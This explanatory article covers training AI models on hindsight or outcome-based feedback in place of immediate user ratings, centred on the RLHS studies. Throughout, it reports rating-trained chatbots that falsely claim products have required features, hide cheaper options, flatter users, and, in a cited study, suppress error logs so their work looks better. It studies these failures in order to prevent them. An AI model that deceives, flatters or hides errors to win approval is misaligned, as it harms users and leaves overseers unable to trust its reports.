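# Judging AI advice after its consequences: hindsight and delayed feedback in place of immediate user approval

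## What is immediate user approval, and what could replace it?

Immediate user approval is a person's judgment of an AI assistant's answer at the end of an exchange, before acting on it, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two replies. Companies train assistants on these judgments so that later versions give more of the answers people liked. This works less well for advice, because its worth depends on what happens once the person follows it. Several groups of researchers have proposed judging the answer later, or by something closer to the result.

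Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets qualifies. Only the chatbot has the specifications. It falsely tells her that the cheapest set has 8K. Pleased to get what she needs at a low price, she gives the chat five stars and buys the set. At home she finds that it is a 4K model, but the company has already recorded her rating. This example adapts one in *RLHS*, for which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated marketplace and trained chatbots on ratings given at the end of the chat. One of their chatbots learned to make false claims about 8K.

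### How a rating becomes training

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model toward answers that evaluators prefer. The evaluator may be a paid contractor, a user or another AI model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that later papers treat as standard. A team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those examples, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, the first model answered 31,000 prompts. The reward model, not a person, scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

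The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Their approval also tracked truth to some extent. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It also made up information about half as often (21% against 41%) in tasks where everything had to come from a supplied text. But these contractors had passed a screening test, and they were not going to spend their own money based on the answers.

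A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it puts out a single number. To learn from choices it needs a rule that connects numbers to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each option has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge picks one option over another is its share of their combined strength. With each strength written as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

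P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that an evaluator prefers the higher-scored answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by one point, and 88% when they differ by two. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Suppose answer A is "the cheapest set has 8K" and answer B is "none of these sets has 8K". If 73 of 100 evaluators who cannot see the specifications prefer A, the reward model learns to score A about one point higher, whether or not A is true.

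A thumbs-up rates a single answer instead of comparing two, so developers can train a simpler model that estimates the probability of a thumbs-up. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained the model on a million examples, over-sampling messages with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the total. They then used the predicted probability of a heart as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

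Once there is a reward model, the developers optimize against it, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the assistant so that answers of that kind become more or less likely. This repeats many thousands of times. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to be maximized as

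average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the assistant in training and π₀ is the assistant before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π's answers have moved from π₀'s, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the reward model, called direct preference optimization (DPO). They start from a known solution to the problem above, in which the best possible assistant gives each answer with its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r expresses the reward in terms of the assistant's own probabilities, as β × log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the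 assistant can learn directly from the choices. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push when the assistant currently ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute, but it doesn't correct a misleading signal because it pursues the same objective from the same choices.

The solution also shows how far a moderate bias can grow. Suppose that before training the chatbot makes the false 8K claim 10% of the time and gives the honest answer otherwise, and that the reward gap is one point, as above. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the false claim by about 7.4, and its share rises to 45%. With β at 0.25, the share reaches 86%. These values of β are only illustrative, but the share rises for any positive β. This can happen even if the evaluators dislike being misled, because they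 cannot tell that the claim is false.

### Why approval can reward flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the general form of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is agreement, praise or reassurance that the evidence does not justify; they study the narrower case of agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that optimization increases such agreement exactly when, among the answers the model would give before this training, agreement correlates positively with exponentially weighted reward. The size of the increase depends on how undecided the model was, and is small if the model almost never gave the false answer. Under strong optimization, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can raise sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. In their computational experiments, rewards often favored agreement, and the models' behavior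 drifted in every configuration they tested. The shopper stated a need rather than a false belief, but the theorem holds for any unwanted feature of an answer, including a false claim that a product qualifies.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people do rate flattering advice more highly, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One dataset held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's community had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

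Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed their conduct or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict they had had and discussed it over eight turns with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale (25% higher) and about half a point less willing to apologize or make some other repair (10% lower). The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where ratings of being in the right increased by 62% and 43%. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other party, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those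 who had read the flattering one.

The same participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". Like the shopper, they could not correct for a distortion they had not noticed. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in the reply but did not detectably change how much it affected their judgment.

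The preference for flattering replies is a difference in ratings between groups, since each participant saw only one kind of reply. RLHF often relies on side-by-side choices instead, and seeing an honest reply next to a flattering one might make the flattery easier to notice. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues mostly measured intentions right after the chat, and did not check later whether the friendships had mended. The study does establish that the rating a company would collect and a reasonable early sign of whether the advice did any good moved in opposite directions.

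Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, but Han and colleagues did something close to that in a live product. They built three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts (zero, 0.1 or 0.3) and ran an A/B test, a trial in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions. Hearts went up by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the heavy one, while scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also began to say goodbye for no reason, because users tend to leave hearts on farewells. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the heavily weighted version. The helpfulness score itself comes from a model of annotators' preferences, so one kind of approval rose at the expense of another.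 The trial did not record whether anyone was worse off.

OpenAI ran into the problem on a larger scale when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and listed better use of memory and fresher data among the possible contributors, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

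User approval also influenced the decision to release the model, and this second role is easier to trace. Before the release, OpenAI's A/B tests indicated that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' preference and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. It began rolling the model back on April 28. User approval had been both part of the training signal and the check on the trained model, and such a check tends to miss errors that the training signal introduced.

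### What could take its place

In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measurement of long-term usefulness. Neither text describes how that measurement works, though the August post mentions that OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a later signal than a thumbs-up, but participants in the *Science* study were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them. A later signal therefore also has to contain something that the assistant's answer could not supply, such as the resolution of the television once it is out of the box.

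Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for users' long-term well-being. They would measure delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress toward goals, instead of what the user endorses at the end of a turn. They accept that immediate approval works well when success is immediately visible, as when code runs or an instruction is carried out, but they worry about relationships, hard decisions and long-term plans. They say immediate approval has lasted because it is plentiful and easy to collect, while later outcomes require follow-up and are hard to turn into a training signal.

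The alternatives differ mainly in who does the judging and when.

| Replacement | Who judges | When | The television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcome | An evaluator, human or AI | Before anyone acts in reality, but after seeing a plausible result | The evaluator learns that the set turned out to be 4K, then rates the chat |
| Delayed judgment | The real user | After acting on the answer | The shopper rates the same chat again a week after delivery |
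| Outcome measure | Nobody; a record replaces the opinion | When the event happens | The shop logs a returned set |
| Reflective endorsement | The user, or someone judging on the user's behalf | At the time of the answer | The shopper considers which answer she would stand by if she knew the facts and kept her purpose in view |

Liang and colleagues call the first approach reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. A world model simulates what the user does next and what follows from it, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing that outcome. The false 8K claim then loses its advantage, because the simulated television is 4K whatever the chatbot wrote. In their experiments, chatbots trained this way served shoppers better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings. No real person has to buy the wrong television, but the training signal is only as good as the simulation.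 In reinforcement learning, "hindsight" also names unrelated techniques, such as hindsight experience replay, in which a robot learns from a failed attempt by treating the place it reached as the goal.

Asking the real user for a delayed judgment removes the need for simulation but creates other difficulties. Someone has to reach the shopper again and get her to answer. She can also judge only by what she has learned since. If she never plays anything in 8K, she may stay content with a 4K set for years and give a second rating as wrong as her first.

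An outcome measure does not rely on opinion. In a study by Liang and colleagues, human participants rated the chat once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the item met their requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep the item or return it. That choice is an outcome measure because it records what the buyer did, and it may not agree with the second rating, which is a judgment of the service. A shopper may keep an unsuitable television because repacking it is a nuisance, or return a good one because it does not fit on the wall. A record of returns also doesn't show which sentence in the chat was at fault, or whether any was.

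Reflective endorsement is the only one of the four that needs neither a wait nor a simulation. The simplest version only changes the question put to raters, which can be enough to change their answers. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants saw little difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 when asked which gave the best advice overall, but preferred GPT-4o when asked about long-term benefit. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies to a person seeking advice twice, once by what that person would most want to receive right now and once by what would most likely help in the longer run. Both rankings are forecasts that don't draw on anything that later happened to the person.

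A question of this kind can help someone who half knows that an answer is merely comforting, but it doesn't help the shopper. She believes the set has 8K, and she would endorse the purchase over a week or over ten years as long as she still believed it. Full reflective endorsement requires better information as well as a longer view, and she can't get that information from the chatbot that misled her.

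## Why should a judgment made after the outcome be harder to distort?

What the chatbot told the shopper affected her rating but not the television in the box. Liang and colleagues turn this observation into a formal argument that relies mostly on two definitions, which differ in only one place.

### Two ways to value the same advice

Set the clock to zero when the chat ends. At each later step t the world is in some state s_t, which includes the true resolution of every set in the shop, and the person takes an action a_t, such as buying a set or sending it back. The person's utility over the next N steps is

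U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = 0 to t = N

The reward r measures how well a step goes for the person, and θ stands for what the person wants, such as 8K at a low price. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

Two things at the end of the chat determine how U will turn out, apart from chance. One is the actual state of the world, s. The other is the person's internal state, z, which covers beliefs, mood and attention and so governs what she does next. Write EU(s, z) for the average utility that follows from a given pair. Nobody judging the chat knows s for certain, so any judgment has to average over the possibilities:

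foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b(s | z) is the probability the person assigns to each state after reading the answer, and P(s | w) is the probability the world model assigns to it based on its own information, w. Developers can keep the chat out of w. If the world model is a language model, they can do this by leaving the transcript out of its prompt.

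The internal state z appears in both definitions because advice is supposed to change what people do. A false claim still affects the hindsight value by leading the shopper to buy the wrong set. In the foresight value, z also changes what she thinks the set is. An assistant can therefore raise the foresight value just by making her more optimistic.

Suppose the three televisions cost $1,010, $1,438 and $1,860, the prices in one of Liang and colleagues' simulated dialogues. This time the two more expensive sets are 8K and the cheapest is 4K. An 8K set is worth $2,000 to the shopper and a 4K set $700. The chatbot says the set it recommends is 8K. She thinks there is a 90% chance that this is true, and she buys whichever set it recommends. Everything that matters happens in one step, so there is no discounting.

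| The chatbot's answer | What she buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The $1,010 set has 8K" (false) | A 4K set | $860 | −$310 |
| "The cheapest set with 8K costs $1,438" (true) | An 8K set | $432 | $562 |

With either answer, she expects a set worth $1,870 on average (0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 700), and the foresight value is that figure minus the price. The false claim has a foresight value $428 higher than the honest answer because she expects an equally valuable set at a lower price. The hindsight value uses what each set is actually worth, and it is $872 higher for the honest answer. If the chatbot lies more convincingly and raises her confidence to 99%, the foresight value of the lie increases to $977, but its hindsight value stays at −$310.

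### How far ahead does the evaluator need to see?

A television shows its resolution within a day of delivery, but advice about a degree or a mortgage may take years to prove good or bad. An evaluator who looks only N steps ahead misses whatever comes afterwards. Liang and colleagues put a limit on the loss. Suppose a developer compares two versions of an assistant by the utility each brings over N steps, and the reward at any step lies between r_min and r_max. Their lemma states that the measured difference between the versions is off by at most

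γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The proof is short. At each step after N the two versions can differ by at most r_max − r_min. The discounts on those steps are γ^(N+1), γ^(N+2) and so on, and they add up to γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). For rewards between −1 and 1, a range of 2, the formula gives these largest possible errors:

| Steps of hindsight (N) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 198 |
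| 10 | 6.3 | 179 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 120 |
| 344 | Practically 0 | 6.2 |
| 763 | Practically 0 | 0.09 |

With γ at 0.9, two assistants can differ by at most 20 points in total, so an error of 6.3 is large and one of 0.09 hardly matters. With γ at 0.99, they can differ by up to 200 points, and the error can still be as large as 120 after 50 steps of hindsight. Reducing it to 0.09 takes 763 steps, or more than 63 years if each step is a month. Reducing it to the same share of the maximum difference as 0.09 is of 20 takes 534 steps. These figures assume the worst case, in which one assistant does as well as possible and the other as badly as possible at every step after the evaluator stops looking. If nothing about the television matters after the first week, stopping there adds no error.

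A theorem then carries the bound over to the evaluator's choices. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational evaluator, meaning one who chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, with utilities in place of scores. The probability of preferring one course of events to another then lies between

σ(c × (D − E)) and σ(c × (D + E)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

D is the difference in utility between the two courses of events, E is the error from the lemma, and c measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better option. If c = 1 and the difference is one point, the probability of picking the better option would be 73% without any error. With γ at 0.9 and 50 steps of hindsight, it lies between 71% and 75%. With only 10 steps, it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.9%.

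Liang and colleagues call ordinary RLHF the "degenerate case" of N = 0, but the comparison is loose. In the theorem, an evaluator with no hindsight counts only what has happened so far, but the shopper at the end of the chat rates a television she imagines owning. The lemma and the theorem show that an evaluator who looks far enough ahead loses little by ignoring what comes later. Neither includes the shopper's false belief, so neither can show that hindsight resists distortion. That resistance comes from the definition of hindsight value, specifically from keeping the chat out of w.

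### What if the world model is wrong?

Liang and colleagues accept that a world model will make mistakes, but they argue that these mistakes do not depend on what the assistant writes, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to manipulate them. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, they call it crucial that the result holds even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model.

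*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the property this argument needs. It calls a process for learning a reward "uninfluenceable" if the reward depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. For example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. If the parents agree, asking reveals an answer that was already settled. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. If banking is the easier way to score well, the child then has a reason to ask the mother. Immediate approval resembles the case where the parents disagree, because the chatbot's own answer determines what the shopper thinks she is getting.

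Armstrong and colleagues also show that it isn't enough for the agent to have no influence on average. A coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded for losing, which is much easier. Each reward still comes up half the time. Similarly, a world model that reads the chat might simulate 8K more often for whichever set the chatbot recommends and less often for the others, while the overall share of 8K sets stays the same. A developer who checked only that share would miss the problem. Leaving the transcript out of the prompt prevents this in every case.

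This kind of independence removes the incentive to distort the simulated outcome, but it does not make the outcome correct. Suppose the world model has no catalogue and gives the $1,010 set an 80% chance of having 8K. The false claim then has a hindsight value of $730 (0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 700 − 1,010), against $562 for the honest answer, and it scores higher whenever the estimated chance is above about 67%. The chatbot cannot raise the estimate by sounding confident, but the training signal now favors sending shoppers to the cheapest set, which the false claim does. So an inaccurate world model can remove the incentive to deceive in order to raise the evaluator's expectations, yet still reward deception that changes what shoppers buy.

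Related proposals have the same limit. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyzes several designs that give an agent no reason to interfere with its own reward, and concludes that they still leave open the problem of specifying a good reward. One design bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. It works only if those beliefs track progress on the task and the reward function interprets them correctly. A hindsight simulation must also meet both conditions.

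Simulating an outcome with the AI's own model can expose a claim that contradicts the model's information, but not a mistake in that information. Suppose a chatbot says the cheapest television is 8K, although the specifications it was given list it as 4K. A separate query that leaves out the chat will probably return 4K, showing the evaluator that the claim was false. If the specifications wrongly list the television as 8K, the simulation will agree with the claim and the evaluator won't notice the error. The method is still useful against flattery and false reassurance, because in those cases the model often has the facts to give a better answer.

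The independence argument also covers only half of the simulation. Liang and colleagues separate a model of the world, which determines what the television is, from a model of the person, which determines what she does. The model of the person has to take the chat as input, or the advice could have no effect on her, so its errors depend on what the assistant writes. Suppose the chatbot says that the cheapest set "supports 8K content". A simulated shopper might take this to mean that a 4K screen can play 8K files, and avoid the set, while many real shoppers would buy it. Training could then reward the chatbot for a sentence that misleads real shoppers, because the simulated shopper understood it correctly.

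### How errors grow with the horizon

A system with a wrong world model can still pick the best answer. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyzes systems that simulate the result of each option, score it and pick the highest score. Such a system picks correctly whenever the best option leads the next by more than twice the error in the scores. The honest answer about the televisions leads by $872, so an error of less than $436 on each answer would not change the choice. A world model could give the 4K set a one-in-three chance of being 8K, and the honest answer would still score highest.

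Over many steps the errors add up. For scores between 0 and 1, the same analysis limits the total error to

ε_eval + min(1, H × ε_sim)

where H is the number of simulated steps, ε_sim the error in each step and ε_eval the error in scoring the final result. With an error of 1% per step, one step adds at most 0.01 and 50 steps at most 0.5. After 100 steps the formula guarantees nothing, because the error could span the whole scale.

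For rewards that arrive at every step, the corresponding result is the simulation lemma, which limits how wrong an estimate of value can be when the model behind it is only approximately right. In the form that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives, the error for one policy, here one version of the assistant, is at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_P × V_max / (2 × (1 − γ))

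ε_R is the largest error in the reward for a single step. ε_P is the largest total gap between the simulated and the real probabilities of what happens next, and V_max is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. Let rewards run from 0 to 2, which keeps the range used above, and let the world model misplace 1% of its probability at every step, which makes ε_P 0.02. With γ at 0.9, the world-model term comes to 1.8 points. With γ at 0.99 it comes to 198, on a scale of 200. The reason, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, is that this term grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps in one case and 100 in the other. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a lower limit on the damage, so 198 is too pessimistic.

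Looking further ahead shrinks the error from stopping early but gives the simulation more time to go wrong, and Liang and colleagues' theorem counts only the first error. With γ at 0.9 and 50 steps, that error is at most 0.09, while a 1% flaw in the world model could add as much as 1.8 for each of the two assistants. For advice on buying a television, the simulation needs only a step or two, so leaving out the world model's error matters little. In the experiments, a smaller and less accurate world model still left shoppers better off than immediate ratings did. For advice on a career choice or a long illness, the world model's error could easily be larger than the error from stopping early.

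### What the evaluator has to get right

Liang and colleagues state their assumptions about the evaluator more explicitly in the first version of their paper, from January 2025. They assume that the person can accurately estimate all the rewards received so far and that the person's preferences, θ, stay constant. A chatbot that persuaded the shopper that resolution hardly matters would break the second assumption, since she could then open the box, find a 4K set and be content.

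The assumption that the evaluator reads rewards accurately is also strong, though the simulation lemma suggests that small misreadings are less dangerous than a faulty world model. If the evaluator misreads the reward by up to 0.1 at every step, the total error is at most 1 point with γ at 0.9 and 10 points with γ at 0.99. This limit grows in proportion to the effective horizon, while the limit for a faulty world model grows with the horizon's square.

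A larger problem arises when the outcome leaves out information the evaluator needs. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. The evaluator correctly judged that the purchase met the rack requirement, but missed the deception because it saw no information about the other machines that would have revealed the $180 overpayment. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to this partial view and warn that it might still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

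### Evaluators who cannot see what the assistant did

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies ordinary RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of the assistant's work. The work is already finished, so the evaluator has nothing to predict. In one example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software and can suppress error messages in the log the evaluator reads. If the log contains nothing about the second installation, the assistant may have skipped it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure. An evaluator who is not suspicious enough prefers this log to one that shows an error message, and RLHF then teaches the assistant to hide errors.

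Lang and colleagues write G for the true value of what happened and B for the evaluator's belief about what happened, given what was visible. G_obs is the average of G under that belief, which measures how good the work looks. They prove that RLHF with unlimited data favors the assistant with the highest average G_obs. If that assistant is not truly the best, and the truly best assistant does not look best, then the favored assistant must show at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the evaluator overestimates its work by more than they would overestimate the best assistant's, and it looks better as a result. The other is overjustification, in which the assistant corrects the evaluator's underestimates in a way that lowers G. For example, it might print long logs that the user would rather not read, to prove that an installation worked.

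The gap closes if the evaluator knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. A shopper who knew that the chatbot always calls the cheapest set 8K would ignore the claim. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, so they also tried to correct for the evaluator's partial view by building the evaluator's beliefs into the training. In tests with a simulated evaluator, this method found the best behavior in three of four settings where standard RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the remaining setting, the feedback did not contain enough information. A successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the method could not infer from the evaluator's choices how much each of the two outcomes was worth.

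Liang and colleagues say that their problem differs in timing from that of Lang and colleagues, who consider only the interaction itself and not what the person does afterwards. But a television's resolution is also a present fact that the shopper cannot see. The more important difference is the source of her evidence. Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on the assistant's actions. They set aside assistants that report on their own work, such as one that manages a person's savings and tells them the balance is growing when it isn't. A shop's chatbot is in the same position, because its description of the television is nearly all the evidence the shopper has.

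Hindsight gives the user evidence that the chatbot did not write, but she still sees only part of what happened. She will discover a failed installation when she tries to run the program, but she may not notice that a backup program has failed until her disk breaks years later. A simulation can do better than waiting in such cases, because a developer can have it report facts the user would not have noticed, such as whether the backup contains any files. This requires the world model to track those facts and the developer to know which ones to show.

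## How is a model trained on simulated outcomes, and what did that achieve?

Deciding which facts to show the evaluator afterwards is easy in a simulated shop, because the shopper needs one feature, such as 8K resolution, and the outcome is whether her purchase has it. Liang and colleagues tested RLHS in a marketplace of this kind in January 2025. Their July 2026 version, published in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The marketplace is still the most closely studied of the three settings.

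### From a conversation to a training example

Two language models generate the training data without human participants. The chatbot is either Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 that are far weaker than current commercial assistants. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulates the customer.

A round begins with a conversation between a chatbot and a customer. The chatbot's instructions list three products with their features and tell it to recommend only from those three. The customer's instructions name the same products without the features and add a requirement, such as "must include 8K resolution". Some customers also want the cheapest product that qualifies. The customer sees the prices in some scenarios and has to ask for them in others. The chatbot's list sometimes omits a feature, such as a television's resolution, so the chatbot could guess optimistically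 that the product qualifies.

The customer then buys one of the three products or leaves. The researchers have the model reason in writing before it decides, then take whichever of the four choices it gives the highest probability.

The customer then learns whether the product she bought has the feature she needed, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. She gets the full set of information under oracle hindsight. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, where a buyer finds out about the product she took home but not about the two she left in the shop.

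The customer gives feedback only at this point. She has also visited a second store, which had the same three options at the same prices but a different chat, and she says which store's service satisfied her more. The researchers used comparisons because they think real users judge a chatbot against their earlier experiences. The preferred chat and the rejected chat together form one training example.

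For each assistant, the team collected 11,000 such comparisons, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The other two tasks used the same number. The team fine-tuned the chatbot with either PPO or DPO, which took a day or two on a single graphics processor. Generating the comparisons took more than two days, with four processors running the simulated customer.

The ordinary RLHF chatbot was trained the same way, except that the evaluator was not given the outcome before answering. Both kinds of training use the same model as the evaluator and ask it the same question, so this is the only difference between them. Both are technically reinforcement learning from AI feedback, because no human rates anything during training.

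In one test scenario, a store sold three 4K televisions, priced at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816. The Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that the two cheaper sets had 8K. The customer bought the $1,021 set and was pleased to have saved $465. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that none of the three had 8K, and the customer left without buying. A customer comparing the two chatbots before seeing an outcome would have good reason to prefer the first.

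### What happened in the simulations?

To measure whether the advice was any good, Liang and colleagues gave each customer a true utility score:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer who buys a product without the required feature scores −1.
- A customer who buys a product with the feature scores 1 if price was not a priority.
- If price was a priority, a qualifying purchase scores the price of the cheapest qualifying product divided by the price paid.

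The score penalizes overpaying only lightly. A customer who pays twice as much as necessary still scores 0.5, while one who buys an unsuitable product loses a full point, however cheap it was. Every customer who leaves scores 0, whether or not the shop had something suitable.

The team generated 1,200 scenarios for testing. These are the results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, with the customers' five-point satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

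| Training signal | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as the world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A rating of 0.97 corresponds to about 4.9 out of 5. Since no customer can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these customers bought a product without the feature they had asked for. On average, they would have done better to leave the shop without buying anything. Their instructions were to reserve the top rating for clear, accurate and highly helpful information, so they were trying to reward accuracy but could not check it.

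Partial hindsight raised utility by 0.89 points, to 0.18. That is still far below 1, but part of the gap is unavoidable because some customers have only three products to choose from, and none meets their requirement. The average satisfaction rating fell to about 3.8 out of 5, so a company that chose its chatbot by that rating would have picked the harmful one. Liang and colleagues report that satisfaction and utility moved together under oracle hindsight.

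The last row of the table tests whether the method needs a stronger model to simulate the outcomes. With Llama-2-7B as its own world model, the chatbot kept 93% of the improvement in utility. That is encouraging for developers who have no stronger model to use. But the world model's task here is simple, since it only has to determine one fact about one product.

As the title of *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) states, training on comparisons can distort a model's own forecasts. This is a further risk if the chatbot under training also simulates the outcomes, because its training could gradually make the simulation less accurate. A developer can avoid this by freezing a copy of the model before training and using only the copy to simulate.

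With immediate feedback, PPO led to significantly lower utility than DPO and a wider gap between satisfaction and utility. This is probably because PPO keeps generating new answers and learns to favor those the reward model scores highly, while DPO learns from a fixed set of chats. Partial hindsight narrowed the gap with both methods and with SimPO, which also learns from fixed comparisons.

### What did immediate feedback teach the chatbot?

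A chatbot that gives false specifications might have become worse at identifying the products' features, or it might still identify them correctly but no longer report them. The difference matters for RLHS because a model that can't identify the features would also make a poor simulator. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) re-examined the marketplace chatbots to find out which had happened. They took the cheapest product in each of the 1,200 scenarios, because an honest answer about it is most likely to disappoint. They made three versions of each scenario, in which the chatbot's information stated that the product had the required feature, stated that it did not, or didn't mention the feature.

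| The chatbot's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training on immediate feedback, the Llama-3-8B chatbot said the feature was present in about two thirds of the cases where its own information showed it was absent.

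The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to each answer to a multiple-choice question about the feature. These probabilities changed much less than its statements to customers did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, but mostly not confused about it. This supports the idea behind using a chatbot as its own world model, since the model mostly retains the facts even when its sales talk contradicts them.

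### How did people respond?

To see whether the difference mattered to people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios with either the RLHF or the RLHS version of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Ten people saw each combination of scenario and model.

Participants read what they were shopping for and which feature it needed. They could ask the chatbot about that feature or the price, then bought a product or declined, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase had the feature, and everyone rated the service again. The regret rate is the share of buyers who then chose to return the item.

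| Measure | RLHF chatbot | RLHS chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

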